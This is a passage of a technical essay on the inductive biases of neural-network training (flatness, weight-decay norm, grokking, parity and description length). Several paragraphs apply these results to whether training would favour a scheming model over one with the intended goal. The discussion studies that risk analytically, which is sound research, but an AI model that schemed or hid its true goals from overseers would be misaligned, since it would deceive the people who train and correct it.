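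The results for Rényi sharpness are better, but they come from smaller image datasets. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, τ was 0.48 for the whole network and between 0.59 and 0.78 for single layers, against −0.05 for the trace of the Hessian. However, the measure has an adjustable setting, and the reported figures use whichever value gave the highest correlation. This makes them look better than they would in a real prediction, where the setting must be chosen before the results are known.

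Training for flatness has also been less successful with language. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that SAM often makes language models worse, even with twice the computing budget. They argue that SAM mainly changes the statistics of the raw scores a model gives to possible next words, and does little to the geometry of the function. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that sharper solutions can appear when models generalise better, and suggests interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the function the network has learned. On that view, a complicated task may require a sharp minimum.

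### Training happens in particular coordinates

These failures count against flatness as a general predictor of performance on new data. An argument about goals, however, depends on which solutions training finds. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to the slope along it, so, as Kristiadi and colleagues explain, the same procedure follows a different path if we rewrite the network in other coordinates. A measure that depends on the coordinates could therefore still describe which solutions the optimiser tends to find.

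Near a minimum, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, the factor for the steepest direction is 0.6 at (1, 1), so the displacement shrinks and training settles there. At (10, 0.1), the factor is −19, so even a tiny displacement grows 19-fold at the next step and training moves away. The two settings compute the same function, but gradient descent with this learning rate can stay only at the first. In general, it can settle only where the largest curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite studies of real networks in which the largest curvature becomes inversely proportional to the learning rate when each step uses all the training data.

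So far this is a preference between two versions of one function, but it becomes a preference between functions if one of them has no version that is flat enough. Suppose two functions fit the data, and the flattest version of the first has a largest curvature of 12, while the flattest version of the second has 30. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle on the first function but never on the second. Rescaling can't reverse this, because the comparison already covers every equivalent version. The result does depend on the architecture, the coordinates and the learning rate.

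How flat a minimum training finds also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, which amounts to using a different metric. When Kristiadi and colleagues measured sharpness in each optimiser's own metric, Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's. A preference for flatness that holds for SGD may therefore not hold for Adam.

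Even raw flatness can be informative when the networks being compared use the same coordinates. *TuneAhead* (2026) adds random noise to a language model's weights after a short trial fine-tuning run and uses the average rise in loss to help predict how full fine-tuning will turn out. It reports that this rise separates datasets on which the model generalises well from those it overfits.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in flatness, though not in the complexity of that function. Flatness can therefore distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal even if the two behave identically in training. But anyone arguing that training favours schemers because they are flatter would have to specify the architecture, optimiser and learning rate, and would need measurements of how sharp each kind of model is. The experiments above don't provide those measurements, because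 they compare models by their accuracy, not by their goals.

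## Small weights as simplicity

Most training runs use weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights at every step. If solutions with small weights tend to be simple, then weight decay already favors simple solutions throughout training. But what counts as simple in this sense depends heavily on the architecture, because the same function can need very few weights in one kind of network and millions in another.

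### Weight decay and the cost of a function

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the data + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the penalty along a weight w is αw, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η also subtracts ηαw from that weight. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.01, every weight loses 0.1% of its value per step. A weight that does nothing to reduce the loss on the data falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

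In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat traces the idea to 1960s methods for stabilising least-squares problems, and its use in neural networks to a 1991 paper by Krogh and Hertz. Training for large models now usually shrinks the weights in a separate operation after each update, so it no longer exactly minimises the total above.

Because rescaling changes the norm but not the function, a measure that belongs to the function takes the cheapest setting:

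cost(f) = the smallest ‖θ‖² among all settings θ that compute f.

The network w₂ · max(0, w₁x) returns 6x for positive x whenever w₁ and w₂ are positive and their product is 6. The squared norm of the weights is 37 at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 6) and 13 at (2, 3). Its minimum is 12, at w₁ = w₂ = √6. In general, the smallest squared norm that gives a positive slope c is 2c.

The weight penalty therefore differs from program length even in this tiny example. It is a hundred times larger for returning 600x than for returning 6x, although the program is only two characters longer. The norm depends on the strength of the output as well as the complexity of the rule, so a fair comparison of two rules has to hold output strength fixed.

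### Why small weights limit memorising

The title of a 1996 paper by Peter Bartlett states that the size of the weights matters more for good generalisation than the size of the network, although the number of weights seems a natural measure of a network's capacity to memorise. Musat also cites 2015 work by Neyshabur and colleagues in support of limiting the norm of the parameters instead of their number.

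A linear classifier shows why the size of the weights can matter more. Suppose it must output +1 or −1 for each of n training examples. Each example has its own identifying feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for the others. The examples also share one small but reliable feature, which is 0.1 when the correct output is +1 and −0.1 when it is −1.

To memorise n answers, the classifier needs a weight of 1 or −1 on each identifying feature, for a squared norm of n. To use the shared feature, it needs a single weight of 10, for a squared norm of 100 however many examples there are. Memorising therefore needs a smaller norm only when there are fewer than 100 examples. If we cap the squared norm at 50, the classifier can memorise at most 50 answers with weights of 1 or −1, even if it has a million identifying features.

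The solution with the smallest weight norm mixes the two methods. With n examples, the rule supplies n/(n + 100) of the output, which is 9% for 10 examples, 50% for 100 and 91% for 1,000.

Theorems for linear classifiers follow the same pattern. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) reviews the support vector machine, which picks the smallest weights that give every training example a correct output of size at least 1. The classical guarantee for a linear classifier with p features is useful only if there are many more than p examples. A guarantee based on the norm depends on the size of the weights and inputs rather than on p, so it can be useful even when features far outnumber examples.

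### Circuit efficiency and grokking

Real networks show a similar competition between memorising and learning a general rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this competition to explain grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising. In the paper, a "circuit" is any internal mechanism that leads from inputs to outputs, a looser sense than the Boolean circuits of earlier sections. A circuit is efficient if it gives the correct answer a high score with a small weight norm.

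Even after a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower its loss by raising the scores of the correct answers. This makes the weights larger, while weight decay makes them smaller. An efficient circuit produces higher scores with the same weight norm, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the inefficient one. If the circuit that generalises is more efficient but slower to learn than the one that memorises, the network memorises first and generalises later.

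Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. Grokking appeared when the general table needed less weight norm to produce the same logits but was slower to learn. When they made the general table need more norm than the memorising one, the simulation never generalised, and when they made the two equally fast to learn, it generalised without delay.

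There is a critical number of examples here too, as in the linear classifier, because only the memorising circuit has to grow with the dataset. The researchers tested this with one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorisation. To isolate the general rule, they trained others on large datasets and kept those in which over 95% of the size of the output came from the trigonometric components that the rule uses. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed more norm to produce the same score, but the general ones did not. The norm needed also varied a lot with the random starting point, and the most efficient memorisers needed less than the general networks.

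The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the general rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples, because memorising them takes smaller weights than the rule does. Nobody had reported this effect. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until accuracy was perfect, then continued on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply to nearly zero, although the networks had seen no new or contradictory data. They call this ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts, because the strength of the penalty doesn't change which circuit needs smaller weights.

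Near the threshold, where the two circuits need about the same weight norm, a network may end up with a mixture of both. In 200 training runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with partial success, such as 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. The theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it. Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory, because a theory in which general rules always replace memorization eventually would not have predicted it.

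Later work still explains grokking mainly through the weight norm. Musat cites a 2026 paper by Boursier and colleagues that describes grokking as two phases, in which training first fits the data and then reduces the norm while still fitting it. The compression experiments of DeMoss and colleagues are consistent with this, since their networks never generalised without regularisation.

However, other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it was slower and often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. Their explanation also requires a clear gap between memorising and general circuits. But a language model combines many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely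 in efficiency and speed of learning.

Memorisation requires a larger weight norm as the training set grows, but this does not favour either a schemer or a model with the intended goal, because both already handle new training examples correctly. Weight decay could still favour whichever produces the same outputs with a smaller norm. A later section describes measurements of this kind for fine-tuning updates that make a model misaligned.

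### Norm, formulas and circuits

Several theorems relate the norm to a measure of complexity that doesn't refer to weights. The simplest is about Boolean functions. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies the discrete two-layer networks that Mingard's thesis relates to logical formulas. The first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit computes one AND condition. For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so the unit represents "x₁ and not x₂". The output layer joins the conditions with OR.

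Each non-zero weight in the first layer has a square of 1 and corresponds to one mention of a variable in the formula. The layer's squared norm therefore equals the length of the formula, and the smallest squared norm among networks that compute a function equals the length of the function's shortest formula of this type. The function "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" needs two conditions with two variables each, so its smallest squared norm is 4.

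In these networks, weight decay penalizes formula length. It multiplies the probability of a function whose shortest formula has length ℓ by about e^(−λℓ), where λ is the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, 100 more mentions of variables in that formula make a function about 2.7 times less likely. The approximation assumes that, for each function, the network with the smallest weight-decay penalty contributes more probability than all the networks with larger penalties that compute the same function.

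Experiments with seven inputs agree with the theory. When the target was whether an odd number of four particular inputs were 1, a network trained with weight decay found exactly the shortest formula, which has eight AND conditions. Because discrete weights can't move by small amounts, the researchers trained mainly by proposing random changes to the weights and accepting or rejecting them. A greedy search that resembles SGD gave similar learning curves.

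Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates the norm to the size of Boolean circuits. The networks are ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to its input. In simplified form, the measure of the weights is

R = Σ |θᵢ| · (how strongly the output depends on θᵢ).

A small R means that most of the network is dispensable. If we delete connections at random, mostly unimportant ones, and strengthen the survivors to compensate, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within an error of ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, however large the original network was. A Boolean circuit of about the same size can then imitate what remains. (The proof uses a more complicated version of R, because the simple argument ignores some of the error.)

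Jacot converts a circuit to a ResNet by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. Each of these operations takes only a few weights, so a small circuit gives a small R.

Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, for example from 1,000 to a million. Minimising R therefore guarantees only a circuit whose number of gates is at most about the square of the smallest possible number. Jacot suspects that this gap is smaller when the intermediate steps of the computation vary smoothly. R also penalises sudden jumps in the output, which take few gates to compute but require large weights in a ResNet.

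The theorem does not show that ordinary weight decay minimises circuit size. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, regardless of how much each weight affects the output. Jacot chose a different measure to avoid the difficulties that the sum of squares causes in deep networks.

### Storing a program in the weights

Musat's theorem links the norm with Kolmogorov complexity itself. It concerns looped transformers, whose memory grows by one position with each loop until the value of one unit tells them to stop. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, and the network can be of any size. For any function f on strings that some program computes for every input,

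(smallest sum of squared weights that computes f) / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Because no non-zero weight is smaller than δ, the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights, and it equals that number if they are all δ or −δ.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks.

We can turn a network with N non-zero weights into a program. Units whose incoming weights are all zero do nothing, so we can delete them, which leaves at most about N units. The program records how many non-zero weights are in each row of each weight matrix, which takes a number of bits proportional to N. It also records the column of each non-zero weight, which takes log₂ N bits, and its value, which takes a few bits on average. Together with a fixed interpreter that runs the network, this makes a program of about N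 log₂ N bits, plus at most a constant multiple of N. A function without a short program therefore can't be computed by a network with few non-zero weights.

**From a program to a network.** Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. A square grid of b × b weights with exactly k non-zero entries can form

b²! / (k! (b² − k)!)

different patterns, and each pattern stands for a different string of bits. Two counters step through the rows and columns so that the network can read the grid, recover the program and write it into memory. A fixed set of further weights imitates a universal computer and runs the program.

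Most of the information is thus in the positions of the non-zero weights rather than their values. For a program of K = 1,000,000 bits, log₂ K is about 19.9, so the formula gives K/log₂ K, or roughly 50,000 non-zero weights, each accounting for about 20 bits.

However, the formula is inaccurate for programs of this size. Musat's explicit construction would use a grid about 2,500 weights wide with about 375,000 non-zero entries, each storing fewer than three bits. The same expressions put the grid within a factor of two of the formula only when the program has about 13 trillion bits. A better construction might get that close with shorter programs.

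The ratio approaches 1 too slowly for the theorem to settle which of two goals needs fewer weights when their programs are close in length. Lengthening a million-bit program by 10,000 bits, the larger of Hubinger's two hypothetical gaps, raises the estimate by about 470 weights, or less than 1%.

Musat also states several limits. The result needs looping, because a network with a fixed number of steps can't run every program, and fixed precision, because a single real-valued weight could store an entire program in its digits. It describes the best possible weights, which training may never reach. The strength of the penalty must also suit the complexity of the task, or the best weights won't compress the data as well as the shortest description would, even to leading order. For a total description of a million bits, each non-zero weight should add about 20 bits to the total.

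The link also does not extend to parameter-space volume in the cases that Musat examined. Suppose we draw each weight of ever larger looped networks independently from the same distribution, which may change with the size of the network. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network we draw ever outputs anything. A short program can therefore have a small-norm network that random sampling almost never finds. Musat leaves open whether the networks with large norms might still be biased towards short programs in some other way.

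| Theorem | Networks | Measure of the weights | Matching notion | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Two layers, first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1 | Sum of squares in the first layer | Length of the shortest formula | Exactly |
| Jacot | ResNets of any size | Sum of absolute values, weighted by influence | Circuit size | To within about a square |
| Musat | Looped transformers with fixed-precision weights | Sum of squares | Program length divided by its logarithm | Ratio approaches 1 for very long programs |

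These notions disagree about the parity of 20 bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. Its shortest formula mentions variables 20 · 2¹⁹ times, so the two-layer network needs more than ten million non-zero weights. A circuit needs only 76 gates, because four gates can combine two bits and 19 such combinations are enough. A looped transformer needs the same small number of weights for 20 bits as for 20 million. Parity is therefore as complex as a function can be when measured by one architecture's weight norm, but very simple when measured by another's. So any claim that weight decay favours simple goals also depends on the architecture.

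### How well the norm predicts performance

If small weights mean simplicity, and simpler networks perform better on new data, then networks with smaller weight norms should generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested weight norm and about 40 other measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. Their main set combined three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. They trained all the networks to the same low loss.

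The norm of the weights barely predicted generalisation. Its rank correlation τ with the gap between training and test performance was 0.073, against 0.484 for the best measure of sharpness. The product of each layer's largest stretching factor, which appears in a well-known theoretical bound, scored −0.537, so networks that were more complex by this measure tended to generalise better. Stronger dropout, which switches off random units during training, usually narrowed the gap but went with larger norms.

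Some of this failure may come from rescaling. The path norm, which sums the products of the squared weights along each path from input to output, reached 0.373. In the two-weight network it equals (w₁w₂)², so it stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function.

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that even such averages are too lenient a test, because a good theory should not fail badly under any ordinary change to the experiment. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each measure by its worst case. For every measure, there was at least one kind of change whose effect it predicted in the wrong direction every time. Norm-based measures did best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

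These comparisons are strong evidence against the norm as a general explanation of good performance. They are weaker evidence about which solution weight decay selects, because many of the networks differ in depth or width, which affects the norm directly. In an argument about goals, by contrast, the two solutions being compared have the same architecture.

### When training does not minimise the norm

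Without weight decay, training can drive the norm up. SGD minimises a norm in linear regression, and researchers hoped it would also do so in deep networks. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, prove that it doesn't in a very small case, where the task is to fill in the missing entry x of a table with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). The network represents the table as a product of two or more matrices and starts from small random weights.

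Any x fits the three known entries perfectly. The sum of the squared entries is x² + 2, which is smallest at x = 0. But with probability at least one half, the missing entry grows without limit as training reduces the error on the known entries towards zero. Every norm of the table then goes to infinity, and the weights must grow too, since small matrices can't have a large product.

Razin and Cohen explain the result as a preference for low rank. A table has rank 1 if one row is a multiple of the other. This table cannot have rank 1, but at x = 10 its rows, (10, 1) and (1, 0), point in nearly the same direction, and a larger x brings them closer. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and carefully matched starting weights, but experiments with ordinary gradient descent were consistent with the result.

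Weight decay would favour the opposite answer. With two matrices, the smallest weights that produce x = 0 have a squared norm of 4, while those that produce x = 10 have a squared norm of about 20. Gradient descent's own bias therefore works against weight decay here, whereas Varma and colleagues suppose that it reinforces weight decay in grokking.

The norm can also be unrelated to the function. A linear classifier that answers according to the sign of its output gives the same answers when we multiply all its weights by 10. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that its error rate therefore doesn't depend on the norm, even though a valid bound on the error does. The norm is informative only because of how training set the weights, and rescaling them afterwards would make it uninformative.

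Many deep networks contain layers of this kind. If a normalisation step divides a layer's outputs by their typical size, multiplying the layer's weights by 10 doesn't change what later layers receive. The weights can shrink almost to zero without affecting the function, so these layers add nothing to the smallest weight norm needed to compute it. That norm therefore can't distinguish functions by what these layers compute.

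Weight decay still affects training in such layers. When the weights are ten times smaller, the gradient of the loss is ten times larger, so each step is ten times longer and the relative change in the weights is a hundred times larger. Shrinking the weights therefore works like raising the learning rate. Weight decay in these layers might influence which goal a network learns, but it would do so by changing the course of training, not by penalizing one goal less than another.

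## Short functions that networks fail to learn

Networks fail to learn some functions that have very short programs, although earlier sections gave some support to the idea that networks favour such functions. Those sections noted, for example, that random parameters often produce functions with repetitive outputs, and that a looped transformer can store a short program in few weights. When a network fails to learn a function with a short program, sometimes the architecture can't represent the function, sometimes it can but only with a tiny share of its parameter settings, and sometimes a good setting exists but gradient descent doesn't find it.

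The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The Python expression `sum(x)%2`, which is eight characters or 64 bits long, computes it for strings of any length.

### A function that depends on every bit

The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has the highest possible sensitivity at every string.

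For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity of parity is 101, while that of the function that returns the first bit is 1. Majority, which is 1 if most of the bits are ones, averages about 8, because flipping a bit changes the output only when the other bits are evenly split. A function with random outputs averages about 50. Parity is twice as sensitive as a typical random function, even though parity has a short program and a typical random function does not.

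### One layer is too few

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every input length. With one layer, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Each attention head at that position returns ratios of weighted sums of the input bits, and the rest of the network combines a fixed number of these ratios, however long the input is. For inputs of n bits, the average sensitivity of such a function grows no faster than √n times a power of log n, while the average sensitivity of parity is n.

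A two-layer transformer can compute parity. Chiang and Cholak gave a construction in 2022, though each position in it must know the total length of the string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues remove this and other impractical assumptions with a four-layer construction, which also works when each position sees only earlier ones, as in language models. Parity also belongs to TC⁰, so the limits on fixed-depth circuits don't rule it out. Some other short programs, such as the hash applied a million times, probably need more depth than an ordinary transformer has, but we need another explanation for why deeper transformers struggle with parity.

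### Solutions that fill little of parameter space

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty of learning parity to attention. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit of a long string normally changes the result only slightly. Layer normalisation can magnify this change because it divides values by their spread, which may be tiny. To compute parity on longer strings, a transformer needs larger weights or stronger magnification, but strong magnification makes the output sensitive to small changes in the weights.

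Their main theorem measures this by moving the parameters a small distance in a random direction. For a function with outputs of 1 and −1, the average squared change in the output on very long strings is at least about

average sensitivity / n,

less a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. The bound is about 1 for parity and approaches 0 for majority and the first bit. It holds however small the movement is, provided the strings are long enough. It also applies to every setting that computes parity, so rescaling the weights can't produce a flat solution. Transformers that compute parity on long strings therefore occupy only a small volume of parameter space.

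The theorem is about very long strings, but Hahn and Rofin saw the same pattern in transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The sharpness of the parity solutions rose steadily with length, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. They also trained transformers on some of the input-output pairs of a random ten-bit function. The transformers learned a function that was less sensitive than the true one and had flatter solutions.

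These transformers learned parity on short strings, but extending it to longer ones is harder. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports that accuracy on longer strings stayed above 96% for majority-type tasks, but that parity tasks did not generalise.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a stronger result about volume. At large enough lengths, a transformer with random parameters almost surely computes a function with many input strings where flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so it has zero volume. The function that returns the first bit also has none, so its volume is zero too, yet transformers learn it well at ordinary lengths. Zero volume in the limit of long strings therefore doesn't show that a function is hard to learn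 at practical lengths.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied one-layer transformers whose parameters lie in a fixed range. They calculated how the solution volume, the share of parameter settings that are correct on every string of length n, changes with n. They also trained such transformers on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them on strings of 511 bits.

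| Function | Program | Share of correct settings | Accuracy at 511 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | `x[0]` | Roughly constant | 100% |
| Majority | `sum(x)>len(x)/2` | Proportional to 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| Bit number k | `x[k]` | Proportional to 1/n³ | 60% |
| Parity | `sum(x)%2` | Zero once n is large | Not tested |

The programs `x[0]` and `x[k]` are equally long, but the share of weight settings that compute the function correctly depends much more on string length for `x[k]`. When strings become ten times longer, this share hardly changes for `x[0]` and falls about a thousandfold for `x[k]`. To look up bit k, attention must peak at the right place for every possible k, and small errors in the weights matter more as k grows. Zhu and Chiang changed the attention formula to remove the fastest-growing error. The share then fell only as 1/n, where n is the string length, and accuracy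 rose from 60% to 85%.

The first-bit function has roughly constant volume here but zero volume in the theorem of Kövér and colleagues. The architectures differ in that Zhu and Chiang strengthen attention as strings get longer, which keeps it focused on one position. Volume was also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Adding a wave-like code for positions made majority's volume shrink much faster, yet accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%. Still, volume predicted these results far better than program length would have.

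### Too little signal for gradient descent

Parity is harder to learn when it depends on an unknown subset of the bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose a random subset of the d input bits and trained a network to predict its parity. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. When d was around 30, the network still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

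The gradient shows why. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct answer, written as 1 or −1, and w one of the weights. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss along w is

E[p(x) · ∂p/∂w] − E[h(x) · ∂p/∂w],

where E is the average over all strings. Only the second term depends on which bits count. It measures how strongly the correct answer correlates with ∂p/∂w, the effect of the weight on the output.

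There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the parities of any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The effect of a weight can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. The squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to the average of (∂p/∂w)², so a typical parity gets only 1/2ᵈ of that total. Adding up over all the weights, the variance of the gradient between subsets is at most

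G² / 2ᵈ,

where G² bounds the average squared length of the vector of all the ∂p/∂w.

With 30 bits, the typical signal is at most about G/33,000. If we estimate the gradient from m random examples, the sampling error is around G/√m, so it takes about a billion examples to bring the error down to the size of the signal. With 100 bits, the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵ of G, which is smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A partial solution also does no better than guessing. If the answer depends on ten bits, a network that uses only nine of them is right half the time.

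The argument holds for any architecture because it does not depend on the form of p. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends it to families of functions that are only nearly pairwise independent. But the examples do contain enough information to identify the subset. Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds it from a number of examples proportional to d, in about d³ steps. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even SGD can learn parities in a reasonable time if it uses small batches and a specially designed starting network.

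This argument doesn't cover the parity of all the bits, where there is no unknown subset. Whether a network learns full parity can depend on its starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network learns it quickly if each hidden weight starts at 1 or −1 at random. If the weights start from the usual Gaussian distribution, gradient descent does no better than guessing unless it runs exponentially long.

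If a unit's d weights and the d input bits are all 1 or −1, and they differ in k places, the unit receives d − 2k. This number determines whether k is odd, which gives the parity of the input up to a fixed sign. Weights drawn from a bell curve blur this information. The target function, and hence its Kolmogorov complexity, is the same for both kinds of weights.

### Training on description length itself

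Perhaps networks would find short solutions if the loss rewarded them directly. Shaw and colleagues, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a loss of this kind for transformers. The ideal version is a two-part code that chooses the function f with the smallest value of

K(f) + log₂ 1/p(Y | X; f),

where p(Y | X; f) is the probability that f gives to the training labels Y for the inputs X. Nobody can compute this in general, and no finite transformer can run every program. The researchers therefore look for codes that are asymptotically optimal. As the transformer gets more layers and a longer context, its shortest code for any dataset must become at most a constant number of bits longer than the ideal one.

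To prove that such codes exist, they store a program in extra tokens in front of the input. The other weights act as an interpreter that runs the program. Each bit of the program adds one bit to the code length, the interpreter adds a constant, and unused tokens add nothing.

To get a loss that works with gradient descent, the researchers use the variational code described earlier, which adds the number of bits needed to encode the weights to the average number needed to encode the labels. Each group of weights shares a reference distribution, a mixture of bell curves that training can adjust. A weight takes few bits if it lies in one of a few narrow curves, so the loss favours networks whose weights cluster around a few values. They prove that codes of this form can also be asymptotically optimal, using a construction whose layers share weights. But the guarantee applies to the lowest possible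 value of the loss, which training may not reach, and its constant may be large compared with the code length for a small task.

They tested the loss on parity, using 100,000 training strings of 1 to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. They also built a solution by hand for their 42-layer transformer, to tell whether a failure came from the loss or from the search. Its layers process the string one bit at a time and flip a running answer at each 1.

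| Starting weights | Loss | Bits for the model | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution has a much lower description-length loss, with a code about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network found by training from random weights. The trained network takes 28 times as many bits as a plain list of the 100,000 labels, so by this measure it didn't compress the data at all.

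To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to reproduce its input, a simpler task. Training again failed to find the short solution. The shared mixture had collapsed into a single curve, whereas the hand-built solution had several narrow ones. They suggest this collapse as one possible reason for the failure.

The experiment covers one small task, and the hand-built network doesn't use the extra tokens from the proof, so the experiment provides little evidence about the asymptotic theory. It also can't separate the effect of a small target region from that of a weak gradient. But it shows that a network can fail to learn a short solution even when it can represent that solution and the loss strongly favours it.

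### Functions that no efficient method can learn

A better optimiser might learn parity, but it could not learn pseudorandom functions if standard cryptographic assumptions are correct. Like the pseudorandom generators described earlier, these functions have short, fast programs, but no efficient test can tell their outputs from random ones without the secret key. An efficient learner that predicted the outputs on new inputs better than chance would provide such a test, so no such learner can exist.

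In principle, a few hundred examples are enough to identify a 256-bit key, because each yes-or-no answer rules out about half of the remaining keys. But searching through all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys would take too long.

Small networks can represent functions of this kind. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, reports that even small circuits of majority gates can compute functions that are too hard to learn, if factoring large numbers is hard. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer, under a different cryptographic assumption. The layer's width has to grow with the input, but it can grow extremely slowly.

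### The kind of simplicity that ReLU networks favour

Theorists study parity and pseudorandom functions because they are hard to learn. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for problems in more ordinary tasks. Instead of using ReLU, they let an algorithm choose the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. The algorithm repeatedly trained new networks and adjusted the function's shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

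For image classification, ReLU was already close to the best choice. Starting from ReLU, the algorithm found a slightly smoother version that performed about the same. Other tasks benefited from networks that compute more complex functions:

- When networks had to predict the class of an image as a number, learned activations raised accuracy, and the more complex networks were more accurate.
- On 16 real-world datasets in table form, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly.
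- On modular addition, the learned activations resembled sine waves. Networks with them learned about ten times faster and largely skipped the long phase of memorisation.

Another experiment used collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function shifted reliance towards the photograph.

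Modular addition has a short program, but its output rises and falls many times, so it counts as complex by the measure that Teney and colleagues use. The simplicity that ReLU networks favour seems closer to smoothness than to short programs. Another activation function can make a different set of functions simple. For example, a single unit that returns cos(π · number of ones) computes parity exactly, giving 1 for even and −1 for odd. (It wouldn't help a network find an unknown subset of bits, because the gradient argument covers every architecture.)

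These experiments used small, fully connected networks. The algorithm also selected activations for accuracy, so the chosen activations may have changed other biases besides the one towards simplicity.

### Intermediate steps and easier examples

Parity becomes much easier if the network writes down intermediate results. After each bit, it can record the parity so far, which depends only on the previous result and the new bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step then stays bounded however long the string is. In their experiments, the solutions remained flat even at around 300 bits.

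Intermediate steps also help when the relevant bits are unknown. Kim and Suzuki studied a one-layer transformer that combines bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. If 8 of 16 bits matter, this takes seven steps. They proved that the network can learn the whole task in one gradient update if training supplies the correct answer to every step. 16 bits form only 120 possible pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of bits, so the signal for each step is not exponentially small. However, whoever supplies the intermediate answers must already know which bits matter.

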